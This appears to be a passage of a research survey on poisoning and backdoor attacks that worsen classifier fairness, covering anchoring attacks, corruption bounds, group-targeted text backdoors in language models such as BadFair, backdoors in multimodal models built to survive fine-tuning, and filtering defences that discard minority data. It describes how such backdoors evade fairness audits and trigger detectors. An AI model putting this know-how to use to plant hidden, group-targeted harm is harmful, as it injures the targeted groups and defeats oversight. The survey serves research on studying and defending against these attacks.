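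Mehrabi and colleagues' competing "anchoring" attacks place falsely labelled examples close to genuine ones from the same group. In the random version, the attacker generated 100 candidate sets of poison and kept one under either of two rules, choosing the set that gave the highest accuracy or the set that gave the largest gaps between groups. The non-random version gave identical results under both rules.

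The table shows percentage-point changes from the clean model, first in accuracy and then in the equalised odds gap. Here the gap is the larger of the between-group differences in true and false positive rates. Sex was the protected attribute. The German data concern credit risk and the drug data concern cocaine use.

| Data and model | Random, kept for accuracy | Random, kept for gaps | Non-random | Proportional |
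|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, naive Bayes | −3.0 / +15.4 | −6.5 / +30.6 | −10.5 / −4.7 | −41.0 / +45.3 |
| German, logistic regression | +2.5 / −1.8 | −6.5 / +37.0 | +1.0 / +5.0 | −23.5 / +82.8 |
| German, decision tree | −1.5 / −5.8 | −10.0 / +21.4 | −7.0 / +17.4 | −21.5 / +76.5 |
| German, nearest neighbours | −0.5 / −11.6 | −1.5 / −1.0 | −2.0 / −14.4 | −18.5 / +32.4 |
| Drug, naive Bayes | −3.1 / +20.0 | −11.2 / +41.9 | −7.5 / +32.7 | −40.5 / +82.5 |
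| Drug, logistic regression | −5.7 / +25.1 | −14.5 / +43.9 | −8.8 / +27.0 | −24.4 / +83.4 |
| Drug, decision tree | −5.7 / −0.3 | −13.2 / +11.3 | −13.5 / +0.7 | −20.5 / +72.9 |
| Drug, nearest neighbours | −7.0 / +7.3 | −7.0 / +8.2 | −7.8 / +6.4 | −24.9 / +74.9 |
| COMPAS, naive Bayes | −1.5 / +13.2 | −6.5 / +37.3 | −3.2 / +4.6 | −41.9 / +77.5 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | −0.3 / +33.6 | −13.4 / +66.5 | −2.8 / +36.7 | −28.1 / +77.0 |
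| COMPAS, decision tree | −1.3 / −5.0 | −1.7 / −3.6 | −1.9 / −4.3 | −30.6 / +77.5 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours | −5.3 / +3.4 | −5.5 / +5.3 | −5.3 / +3.4 | −4.4 / +15.9 |

The proportional attack widened the gap most in every row. But these experiments used as many poisoned examples as clean ones, and in eleven of the twelve rows the attack lowered accuracy by at least 18 points, which any developer would notice. In the remaining row, the nearest-neighbour model on COMPAS, it lowered accuracy slightly less than the other attacks did and widened the gap about three times as much.

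Random anchoring, an older method, provides the best example of hidden damage. It lowered the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS by only 0.3 points but widened the equalised odds gap by 33.6 points and the demographic parity gap by 15.5. It had little effect on the COMPAS decision tree. Solans and colleagues also found that poison optimised against logistic regression transferred less well to decision trees and random forests than to other models.

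The two fairness gaps can move in opposite directions. For naive Bayes on COMPAS, random anchoring kept for accuracy raised the equalised odds gap by 13.2 points but lowered the parity gap by 3.2 points. Someone monitoring only approval rates would have concluded that the model had become fairer.

Chan and Tong also prove that unlimited poison can make a naive Bayes classifier predict from group membership alone, which raises both gaps to their maximum of 100 points. The classifier then stays accurate only if group membership predicts the outcome well. Predicting from sex alone would be about 62% accurate on the German data, 59% on the drug data and 51% on COMPAS, based on the group sizes and outcome rates in the training data.

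That makes some of the accuracy losses puzzling. The parity gap for naive Bayes on COMPAS rose by 77.6 points, so the poisoned model must have relied heavily on sex. If its accuracy ended near 51% after falling 41.9 points, it must have started near 93%. Yet Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that models trained on the full COMPAS data do little better than always predicting the more common outcome.

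The comparison has no error bars. The German test set has about 200 people, and if it resembles the training set, the true positive rate for the smaller group is computed from about 23 of them, with a standard error near 10 points. Chan and Tong also describe only one split into training and test data, so the attacker may have chosen among the candidates using the same test data that produced the final scores. Chance could easily explain the small changes on the German data, but not the largest ones.

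### A limit that holds for every learner

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, asked whether any training method could prevent this kind of harm. In their model, each training example has probability $\alpha$ of being marked, and the attacker can replace the marked examples with any others, including ones with false labels and false group memberships. The attacker knows the training method, the clean data and the true distribution, while the learner sees only the corrupted data.

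Let $P_0$ be the minority's share of the population. Their Theorem 3 states that there is a finite set of possible classifiers for which, whatever the training method, some distribution and some attacker produce the following result with probability at least one half. The learner returns a classifier with the best accuracy available in the set, but its demographic parity gap exceeds that of an equally accurate alternative by at least

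$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0},\,1\right\}.$$

However much data is available, 1% corruption makes the excess gap at least 1 point if the minority is half the population, 10 points if it is 5%, and 100 points if it is 0.5%.

Konstantinov and Lampert prove their bounds by constructing two populations that look identical after corruption. A small version of the argument uses four kinds of loan applicant. Let $\eta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and assume $\eta$ is small compared with $P_0$.

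| Applicants | Share | Group in population 1 | Group in population 2 | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1-P_0-\eta/2$ | Majority | Majority | Yes |
| B | $P_0-\eta/2$ | Minority | Minority | No |
| C | $\eta/2$ | Minority | Majority | Yes |
| D | $\eta/2$ | Majority | Minority | Yes |

The learner must choose between a model that approves A and C and one that approves A and D. Each wrongly refuses a share $\eta/2$ of applicants, so they are equally accurate in both populations. In population 1, the second model approves everyone in the majority and nobody in the minority, which is a gap of 1. The first model approves some of the minority and refuses some of the majority, so its gap is smaller by

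$$\frac{\eta}{2P_0(1-P_0)}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{2P_0}.$$

In population 2, the models swap roles. The attacker replaces the marked examples with more C and D applicants, as many as the genuine ones that remain, and records a false group for each. The training data then look the same in both populations, so any learner must pick the less fair model at least half the time in one of them. Small groups are most vulnerable because a fixed number of false records makes up a larger share of a small group.

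The theorem concerns the worst case, and the outcome depends on which classifiers the learner can choose from. If the learner could also approve A, C and D together, it would make no errors in this example. A learner that could approve everybody could always achieve perfect parity by doing so, but it would lose accuracy.

Equal opportunity compares only true positive rates, so its exposure depends on how many members of the minority are truly positive. Suppose the minority is 10% of the population and a fifth of it is positive, while positive members of the majority make up 30% of the population. With 1% corruption, the corresponding bound is about 24 points, compared with 5 for demographic parity.

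Konstantinov and Lampert also describe learners whose excess gap grows no faster than a constant times $\alpha/P_0$ if the training set is large and some classifier is best on both accuracy and fairness. However, the constants leave a wide range between the lower and upper bounds. With groups of equal size and 1% corruption, the lower bound on the excess gap is 1 point and the upper bound for these learners is about 45 points.

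### What randomised decisions can fix

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, give the learner more options by letting it randomise. With some probability, the classifier replaces its usual answer with a weighted coin toss, using different probabilities for each group. The classifier must satisfy a fairness constraint exactly on the corrupted data, and they ask how much accuracy it loses on clean data compared with the best fair classifier.

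Under demographic parity, the loss is at most proportional to $\alpha$, the same as without any fairness constraint. To see why, let $r$ be a group's share of the population. Corruption can change the group's apparent approval rate under a fixed classifier by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\alpha)r+\alpha}.$$

This change can be large for a small group, but randomising enough decisions to offset it affects only a small share of the population.

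Equal opportunity is harder to repair, and the loss can grow with $\sqrt{\alpha}$, which is 10% when $\alpha$ is 1%. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the truly positive people in each group, and the attacker makes the rate in a small group appear to be 100%. To bring that rate back to 95%, the learner would have to single out the few people responsible for the change. It may be easier to raise the other group's rate to 100%, but this produces more false positives.

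Equalised odds is even worse, because the attacker can distort both error rates in a small group and the constraint then forces the same rates on everyone else. The loss can stay above a fixed amount however small $\alpha$ is, provided the group is small enough too.

Blum and colleagues contrast their result for parity with a constant loss of accuracy that they attribute to Konstantinov and Lampert. However, the accuracy loss in Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems is also at most about $\alpha$. The excess unfairness in those theorems can be constant when the minority is no larger than roughly $\alpha$.

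A classifier can satisfy parity on corrupted data and still be unfair on clean data, and Blum and colleagues do not bound that unfairness. High overall accuracy does not protect the small group either. If a group makes up 1% of the population and $\alpha$ is 1%, the attacker can shift its apparent approval rate by 50 percentage points. Offsetting that shift within the group requires changing decisions for at least half of its members, who are only 0.5% of the population. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy can remain optimal even when almost all the useful information about the smaller group is gone.

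*Multigroup Robustness* (2024) offers a different guarantee, in which the change in a group's average prediction depends on how much of that group's own data the attacker corrupted. This protects a group from poison placed outside its data, but not from an attacker who targets the group directly.

### Whether fairness constraints make models more fragile

A fairness constraint gives a small group more influence over the whole model, so the group's poisoned examples gain influence too. Chang and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on COMPAS, adding poison equal to 10% of the clean data and repeating each experiment 100 times. The table shows the equalised odds gap between Black and white defendants on clean test data, in percentage points. The column headings give the largest gap the constraint allowed on the training data.

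| Attack | No constraint | 10 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Selected examples, aimed at accuracy | 26 | 19 | 30 | 27 |
| Selected examples, aimed at accuracy and fairness | – | 29 | 37 | 53 |
| Selected or relabelled, aimed at accuracy | 28 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Selected or relabelled, aimed at both | – | 28 | 39 | 55 |

In the second and third rows, the attacker could only choose which genuine examples to add, with their recorded labels. In the strongest attack, most of the added examples were Black defendants with the rarer label. The unconstrained model got almost all of these examples wrong, which suggests that it largely ignored them. The constrained models partly fitted them and became less accurate on ordinary people, especially in the majority group. The unconstrained model lost more accuracy on the minority group than on the majority.

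The comparison between 55 points and 28 exaggerates the effect of the constraint, because Chang and colleagues give no test gap for the unconstrained model under the attacks aimed at both accuracy and fairness. When selected examples were aimed only at accuracy, the gap rose by 20 points under exact fairness and by 5 points without a constraint, but the final gaps were almost the same, at 27 and 26 points. These attacks were also visible in overall accuracy, since the constrained models were hardly more accurate than a constant prediction when the poison reached 20% of the clean data.

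The experiments by Van and colleagues suggest that fragility depends on the constraint. The table compares their loosest and strictest limits on the training gap, 12 and 5 points, for attacks aimed only at fairness. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the test gap, in percentage points relative to the unpoisoned model with the same limit.

| Constraint | Attack | Loosest limit | Strictest limit |
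|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | Selected examples | −9.7 / +1.8 | −14.6 / +10.3 |
| Equalised odds | Altered features | −4.2 / +8.7 | −5.1 / +12.5 |
| Demographic parity | Selected examples | −3.4 / +2.0 | −1.8 / +0.4 |
| Demographic parity | Altered features | −0.4 / +7.1 | +2.3 / +6.4 |

Tightening the equalised odds constraint made both attacks more damaging, while tightening the parity constraint did not. Blum and colleagues also rank equalised odds as the more fragile constraint, but their theory concerns worst-case accuracy, whereas these results are averages from one data set. A developer who expects poisoned data may therefore have reason to prefer parity, but only if equal approval rates are an appropriate goal.

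### Beyond small tables

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simple models trained on tables of a few hundred to several thousand people. Even the clean results depend on how researchers prepared the data. Van and colleagues drew their clean training and test sets from the 60% of people whom an initial model found easiest to classify, and made the rest available to the attacker. Chang and colleagues also removed hard cases from the clean and test data. This filtering raised clean accuracy on COMPAS to about 95% in Van and colleagues' equalised odds experiments, and made the available poison unusually different from the test data. Both teams found similar patterns on the larger UCI Adult census data, but they filtered those data in the same way.

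Attacks on fairness may need more poisoned examples when the data are images, since Gupta and colleagues found that groups in photographs were harder to damage than groups in census records. Chan and Tong leave other kinds of data, and models trained for fairness, to future work.

Researchers have extended these attacks to federated learning, where participants can tamper with the model updates they send as well as with their data. *Fairis* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes the EAB-FL attack, which hides bias in parts of the model with little effect on overall accuracy. It also reports that the attack in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (2025) increased disparity by up to 90%, and that the existing fairness method FairFed did not contain it. If that increase is relative, a gap of 5 points would grow to at most 9.5, a smaller change than many of those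 on COMPAS.

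## Backdoors that harm one group only when triggered

The fairness attacks on loan and crime data cause errors on ordinary inputs, so an audit that breaks clean accuracy down by group can find them. A backdoor can leave every group's clean accuracy almost unchanged and harm one group only when the trigger is present. To find that harm, an evaluator also has to break down results on triggered inputs by group.

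Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, define the disparity in a way that covers both cases. Let $D$ be a set of test inputs and $\tau(D)$ the same inputs with the trigger added. The disparity is the gap in accuracy between the attacked group and everyone else:

$$\Phi(D)=\left|A_{\text{others}}(D)-A_{\text{attacked}}(D)\right| .$$

The attacker wants $\Phi(D)$ to be close to zero and $\Phi(\tau(D))$ to be large.

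### An ordinary text backdoor works on both groups

A backdoor can work almost equally well on different groups. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) reports an example using Jigsaw, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. An established attack called RIPPLES inserts rare words into training comments from all groups and labels those comments non-toxic. The trigger then worked on 98.1% of comments on Jewish topics and 97.9% of the others.

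The gap in clean accuracy did not change consistently either. It was 2.7 percentage points without an attack, 3.9 with RIPPLES, and 2.0 in a second test of poisoning that ignored groups. This is good evidence that not every backdoor has a fairness side effect, though it comes from one data set, one model and a very strong trigger. When a trigger works on 98% of all inputs, there is little room for its success rate to differ between groups.

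A trigger that succeeds equally often on two groups can still harm one more than the other, because it can't cause an error on an input that already belongs to the target class. If a share $p$ of a group's inputs is in the target class, and the trigger works on a share $s$ of the rest, it can cause errors on at most $(1-p)s$ of the group's inputs. Suppose 30% of comments on one topic are toxic and 10% on another. A trigger that makes 98% of toxic comments on each topic pass as non-toxic would let through toxic comments equal to 29% of all comments on the first topic and 10% on the second.

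Something similar may apply to Jigsaw. The clean model's positive prediction rate differed by 14.3 points between the two groups, which suggests that toxicity was more common in one of them. Yet Xue and colleagues report an accuracy gap of only 0.4 points on triggered comments, which is hard to explain if they scored all comments. Attack success by group is the safer figure to use.

### Making a trigger depend on the group

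Poisoning only one group's examples is not enough to confine the harm to that group. When Xue and colleagues added the trigger and false labels only to comments on Jewish topics, the trigger worked on 97.6% of those comments and 97.4% of other comments. The model had learned to associate the trigger with the target class regardless of topic.

BadFair therefore also adds the trigger to examples from the other groups but keeps their labels correct, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger outside the attacked group. Attack success fell to 24.4% for the other comments, but it also fell to 79.5% for the attacked group. Optimising the trigger words on a substitute model lowered success to 21.8% for the other comments and raised it to 91.1% for the attacked group.

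The table shows results for three language models on three tasks. In Twitter-EEC, the attacker wants the model to classify sentences about women as negative. In AgNews, the attacker wants it to classify news about Asia as sport. Each arrow points from the clean control's value to the poisoned model's value. Accuracy and attack success are in per cent, gaps are in percentage points, and each figure is an average over five runs.

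| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy gap | Attack success, attacked group | Attack success, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, RoBERTa | 89.3 → 88.4 | 2.67 → 3.15 | 91.1 | 21.8 |
| Jigsaw, XLNet | 91.0 → 89.5 | 2.11 → 3.09 | 92.3 | 19.7 |
| Jigsaw, Llama-3 | 91.5 → 91.2 | 1.97 → 2.11 | 95.6 | 22.0 |
| Twitter-EEC, RoBERTa | 86.9 → 85.7 | 3.18 → 4.02 | 78.4 | 27.1 |
| Twitter-EEC, XLNet | 89.2 → 88.9 | 2.25 → 2.41 | 80.3 | 26.8 |
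| Twitter-EEC, Llama-3 | 90.7 → 89.3 | 2.06 → 2.38 | 84.1 | 24.3 |
| AgNews, RoBERTa | 89.8 → 87.2 | 0.51 → 1.21 | 95.5 | 13.6 |
| AgNews, XLNet | 90.6 → 89.9 | 0.22 → 0.93 | 94.7 | 11.5 |
| AgNews, Llama-3 | 90.7 → 90.1 | 0.32 → 0.88 | 95.3 | 9.2 |

The clean gap grew in all nine cases, so the attack probably has some effect on ordinary inputs. But the average increase was only about half a point, while attack success differed between groups by 51 to 86 points. Some of the attack success in the other groups is probably ordinary error, since the clean models also misclassify about a tenth of inputs.

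The attack was less selective when less of the training data was poisoned. When 1% of the Jigsaw training comments carried the trigger, the attack worked on 82.2% of the attacked group and 42.3% of the others.

### What audits and detectors found

Xue and colleagues also ran a fairness audit on clean Jigsaw comments. The equal opportunity gap rose from 7.4 points in the clean model to 8.2 in the poisoned one, and the demographic parity gap rose from 14.3 to 18.5. They describe the two models as similar on all the measures, but the rise in the demographic parity gap may be more than noise.

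Their comparison with label flipping gives a rough estimate of the attacked group's size. Flipping that group's labels lowered overall accuracy by 18.1 points and produced a 75.8-point gap between the groups. If accuracy on the other comments did not change, the group made up about a quarter of the 9,732 test comments. With groups of that size, the difference between two independently measured parity gaps would have a standard error of at most about 1.7 points, so a change of 4.2 points is fairly large. An auditor would still need a clean control to notice it, because a gap of 18.5 points does not look unusual next to one of 14.3.

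Even an evaluator who knew the trigger could underestimate the attack by looking only at the average success rate. The backdoor works on 91% of toxic comments on Jewish topics, but if those made up a quarter of the toxic comments, the average would be about 39%.

The same mixing of groups seems to defeat detectors that search for a trigger. Xue and colleagues tested two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models for each attack. Given 20 clean examples per class, the detectors search for words that push inputs into another class. PICCOLO detected 49 of the 50 RIPPLES models but only 6 of the 50 BadFair ones. DBS detected all 50 RIPPLES models but only 9 of the BadFair ones. Neither raised more than two false alarms in either test.

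A version of PICCOLO that searched for a trigger separately in each group did somewhat better, classifying 14 of 20 models correctly. The 95% Wilson interval is 48% to 85%, so its accuracy could still be little better than guessing. The defender must also know which groups to search.

### A gap that survives further training

Developers often train a published model further on their own data, which tends to weaken a backdoor. Luo and Shu designed a backdoor attack to survive this further training in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. The trigger combines faint noise across the image with extra text in the question. During the attack, they repeatedly train the model on clean data and readjust the trigger so that it relies on features that later training is unlikely to change.

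One test used HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images, with female patients as the attacked group and "melanoma" as the target class. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, accuracy with the trigger present was at first 11.3% for female patients and 60.5% for male patients, a gap of 49.2 points. After two more rounds of training, the gap was still 27.6 to 33.0 points, depending on the training method. Two older attacks, including an adapted BadFair, started with larger gaps but ended with gaps of 5.9 to 10.1 points.

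The next table shows the percentage accuracy after both rounds with the simplest training method. The figures for Qwen and DeepSeek follow from the overall accuracies and gaps that Luo and Shu report. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 77 images from female patients and 133 from male patients.

| Model | Female, clean → triggered | Male, clean → triggered |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 96.1 → 62.3 | 95.5 → 93.2 |
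| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 58.4 → 0.0 | 51.9 → 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 87.0 → 3.9 | 77.4 → 73.7 |

In LLaVA and DeepSeek, the trigger lowered accuracy almost only for female patients. In Qwen, it also lowered accuracy for male patients by 35 points, so the 16.5-point gap between the groups greatly understates the total harm. The gap alone does not show whether the trigger harmed one group or both, but each group's accuracy with and without the trigger does.

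The triggered gap in LLaVA is about five standard errors wide, too large to be chance. The clean gap is much less certain. Luo and Shu stress that it was below 1.5 points on HAM10000 after the last round, but its standard error is nearly 3 points. Their tables list it as 0.6 points in one place and 1.9 in another, apparently for the same model, a difference of a single image. But the clean gap was about 8 points when the attacker released LLaVA, and it was still 9.6 points in DeepSeek at the end. These two larger gaps favoured female patients. Without a clean control, nobody can tell whether the attack caused them, but an auditor who broke down clean accuracy by sex would have seen them.

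It is also unclear how well the experiment isolates persistence. The scenario assumes the victim trains on private data the attacker can't reach, but the set-up description mentions poisoning 10% of the training data "at each stage". If that included the later rounds, continued poisoning could have maintained the gap. The number of test images also changes between rounds, so part of the change in the gap may come from testing on different images.

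On CheXpert chest X-rays, where male patients were the attacked group, the gap fell from 22.7 points to between 13.7 and 15.3. With the simplest training method, the trigger lowered accuracy for male patients by 11 points and raised it for female patients by nearly 9, so almost half of the change in relative accuracy came from the improvement for female patients.

Luo and Shu also conclude that replaying old training data, a common way to stop models forgetting, strengthens the backdoor. They report a gap of 71 points with replay and 58 to 69 points with the other methods, but their main results give 28 to 33 points for those methods, so this comparison is unreliable.

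Furth, Khreishah and colleagues (2025) report in *Unfair Trojan* that a backdoor attack on fairness in federated learning raised the demographic parity measure by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. A gap of 10 points would grow to 13 if that increase is relative, or to 40 if it is in percentage points. An audit on clean data could find the gap only if the gap does not depend on the trigger.

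### Equal attack success can still mean unequal harm

Backdoors that nobody designed to discriminate may still work better on some groups. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in a network that extracts features from faces. The attacker tampers with the network instead of the victim's training data. The victim then trains a classifier on the network's features to sort faces into five race categories. The trigger, a digital thickening of the eyebrows, pushes faces into the category "White".

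Attack success for the other four categories ranged from 99.1% to 99.7%. Clean accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +2.2 points across the five groups. In the category "Others", it was 27.9% before the attack and 27.1% after, a difference of three images out of 351. An evaluator who looked only at worst-group accuracy after the attack could easily have blamed the backdoor for low accuracy that existed before the attack.

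Chen and colleagues conclude that attack success does not differ much between race groups. But the race groups in this test are also the classes, so the harm is very unequal. When the trigger is present, the model correctly classifies less than 1% of faces in the four non-White categories, while White faces are presumably still classified correctly. By the definition in *Anchoring Bias*, the disparity on triggered inputs would be close to 100 points.

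Some people naturally have thick eyebrows, which could activate a backdoor that uses them as a trigger. Chen and colleagues note that their own triggers, which include glasses, beards and red lips, may be more common in some groups than in others, but they did not measure how often natural features activate the backdoor. If they do activate it, people with those features would be harmed on clean inputs too, as with the clean-image backdoors.

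### Weak triggers succeed unevenly

The near-equal rates for RIPPLES and for the eyebrow trigger both come from triggers that almost always work. Wei, He and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks*, studied much fainter ones. They measured the spread of attack success across $C$ classes by its variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)^2,$$

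where $a_c$ is the attack success rate for source class $c$ and $\bar a$ the overall rate. The variance grew as the trigger became fainter. On ImageNet-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and a barely visible trigger, one attack succeeded on 49.5% of images overall but on no more than 30% in several classes.

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If classes are equally common, the variance between them can't exceed $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the average. The standard deviation is therefore at most 10 points when the average is 99%, but can reach 50 points when the average is 50%. This forces a strong trigger to be fairly even across classes but leaves room for a weak one to be uneven.

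Wei and colleagues blame the choice of training images. The attack, FUS, selects images predicted to make the backdoor more effective, and with a faint trigger it selected many more images from some classes than from others. Their own method, which selects equal numbers from each class, raised overall success to 57.5% and success in every class to above 50%. However, it also uses a different rule for choosing images within a class, so the comparison does not prove that balancing the classes caused the improvement.

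Other evidence on whether the number of poisoned images per class matters is mixed. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on imbalanced data, randomly chosen poisoned images came mostly from common classes. When they trained the networks with image distortions tailored to each class, success rates for both established dirty-label attacks stayed within 4 points across common, medium and rare source classes. But with logit adjustment and a common target class, one of these attacks succeeded on 89% of images from common classes and 64% from rare ones. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022), which introduced FUS, found that the method selects more images from classes resembling the target, such as automobiles when the target is "truck". Random images with the same mix of classes worked no better than other random images, so the mix did not explain the method's higher average success, though it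 could still affect how evenly that success is spread.

For clean-label attacks, success depends more on the target class. In Pang and colleagues' imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, the attack that distorts images before marking them succeeded 87% of the time for common targets, 95% for medium ones and 34% for rare ones. Rare classes have few images to mark, but class size doesn't fully explain the differences. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) tested the wave-pattern trigger on four target classes with 1,500, 900, 300 and 150 images, and success was 48%, 44%, 2% and 16%. Choosing the marked images more carefully raised success for the 300-image class to 24%. The same trigger can therefore look harmless or dangerous depending on which target class is tested.

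### Triggers that work on other classes

A backdoor can also affect classes that the attacker never poisoned. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, added 1,000 automobile images that carried a trigger and were labelled as trucks to the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained 25 networks with a trigger of four altered pixels and 25 with a faint pattern over the whole image. The triggers worked on about 97% to 98% of automobiles, and average clean accuracy was 91.2% to 91.3%, against 91.5% without an attack.

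Xiang and colleagues then added each network's trigger to test images from the eight classes that were neither source nor target. Many networks also classified a large share of the images from some of these classes as "truck". Xiang and colleagues call this "collateral damage", a term that Jagielski and colleagues use for errors on clean inputs outside the attacked group. In these backdoored networks, the errors appear only with the trigger, so neither clean accuracy by class nor attack success on automobiles would reveal them.

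According to Xiang and colleagues, the trigger also worked on some other classes because they resemble the source class. Whenever their detector identified a backdoor's target class correctly but its source class incorrectly, the trigger had caused the networks to classify more than 88% of images from that incorrect source class as "truck". The BadFair experiments suggest this happens because the only triggered images in the training set were automobiles with false labels, so the networks had no correctly labelled examples from which to learn to ignore the trigger on other classes.

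## Poisoning defences that discard minority data

A defence against poisoning can harm a group that no attacker targeted. Many defences clean the training set by removing examples that are hard to learn or that pull the model in an unusual direction. Poisoned examples often fit this description, but so do clean examples from small groups. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such filtering harms the smallest groups. They also found that methods meant to help small groups strengthen the poison.

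### Why honest exceptions look like poison

The experiments used two image sets in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the class. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of landbirds and waterbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, and landbirds on water make up 3.8%. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and 0.9% of the images show blond men.

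A model trained on CelebA quickly learns that men are rarely blond. Given a photo of a blond man, it predicts "not blond" and has a high loss. The loss is also high if an attacker labels a dark-haired man as blond, because the model again predicts "not blond". A filter that uses only the loss cannot distinguish the correctly labelled blond man from the mislabelled dark-haired man.

Poison and minority data are hardest to tell apart when the attacker adds few examples. Wu and colleagues found that poison with a consistent trigger becomes easy to learn once there is enough of it. Some defences therefore look for examples that are unusually easy to learn, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that such defences would miss small attacks.

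A filter designed to protect privacy has a similar side effect. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested one on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which colour usually indicates the class. The filter removed more digits from the groups with unusual colours, and accuracy on those groups fell. In a test without the filter, an audit measured how much a trained model revealed about one planted example. The lower bound on this privacy loss was 1.145 for a minority-group example and 0.043 for a majority-group one. The model had apparently memorised the minority example, so a filter that targets memorised examples will tend to remove minority examples.

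### What the EPIc defence costs the smallest group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes examples during training if their gradients resemble few others. An example's gradient describes how it would change the model. EPIc eventually removed nearly all the poison, but it removed images of waterbirds on land and of blond men at a similar rate. It removed far fewer images from the large groups.

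They measured the effect on accuracy by comparing ordinary EPIc with a version that never removed minority images and another that removed them as early as possible. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs, followed by overall accuracy. The single-image attack is a clean-label attack on five chosen images.

| Data and attack | Minorities spared | Ordinary EPIc | Minorities removed early | Overall accuracy, spared → ordinary |
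|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (10% sample), backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 | 93.9 → 94.0 |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 | 95.5 → 95.0 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 | 94.6 → 94.2 |
| Waterbirds, single images | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 | 95.8 → 94.6 |

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower with ordinary EPIc than with the version that does not discard minority examples, while overall accuracy was nearly the same. If blond men are the worst group and make up 0.9% of the test set, a 14.3-point drop in their accuracy lowers overall accuracy by only 0.13 points.

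The standard error of the 14.3-point gap is about 3.2 points, judging by the variation between runs. The three gaps on Waterbirds are 3.2, 3.8 and 6.7 points, with standard errors of 3.8, 2.5 and 4.7. None of these is convincing alone, though all three are in the same direction. When the attacker doubled the amount of backdoor poison on Waterbirds, the gap was only 0.3 points.

The CelebA result also depends on how much data the model had. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues used a random tenth of the data for their main test and repeated it with larger samples:

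| Share of CelebA | Minorities spared | Ordinary EPIc | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3 ± 1.6 | 43.1 ± 5.5 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3 ± 1.9 | 46.4 ± 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9 ± 5.8 | 43.6 ± 3.0 | 2.3 |

The paper describes the gap as persistent, but with the full data it is smaller than its standard error of 3.8 points. The gap narrowed mostly because accuracy fell in the version that spared minorities, which is hard to explain, since more data would normally raise accuracy.

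These comparisons don't show how much worse EPIc is than having no defence. The version that spares minorities still removes images from the large groups, so it raises the minority's share of the training set and may do better than training without a defence. In a separate test on the full CelebA dataset, training without a defence had a worst-group accuracy of 41% to 47% under a subpopulation attack. Ordinary EPIc's 43.6% falls within that range, so it may have done little harm to the worst group there, although the attack and the training settings differed.

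The benefit of the defence is just as uncertain. The backdoor worked on at most 0.3% of test images in all three versions of EPIc, but Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues give no success rate for the same training without EPIc. The single-image attack had the same average success rate in every version, 13.3%, equivalent to two successes in 15 attempts.

They also selected each final model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. A developer without such labels would probably choose by overall accuracy and could end up with a model that is less accurate on the minority.

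### Methods for minorities that amplify poison

Even without an attack, models trained in the ordinary way often perform poorly on small groups. Some methods try to correct this without group labels by finding examples that are hard to learn and giving them more weight. Just Train Twice (JTT) first trains a heavily restricted model and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a data set in which those examples appear many times (100 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA). A related method, GEORGE, groups examples by the model's internal representation and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

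Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues counted how much of each group these methods picked out for amplification, in per cent:

| Method and data | Attack | Poison | Smallest group | Landbirds on water | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 94.6 | 36.9 | 5.0 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Subpopulation | 98.2 | 94.6 | 38.7 | 4.8 |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Single images | 100.0 | 96.2 | 35.3 | 5.4 |
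| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 99.9 | 96.7 | – | 9.8 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 98.5 | 93.4 | – | 12.5 |

Both methods found nearly all of the smallest group, as intended, but they found an even larger share of the poison. On three other image sets, JTT picked out 97% to 100% of the poison and at most 10% of any group of clean images, so it mainly helped the attacker.

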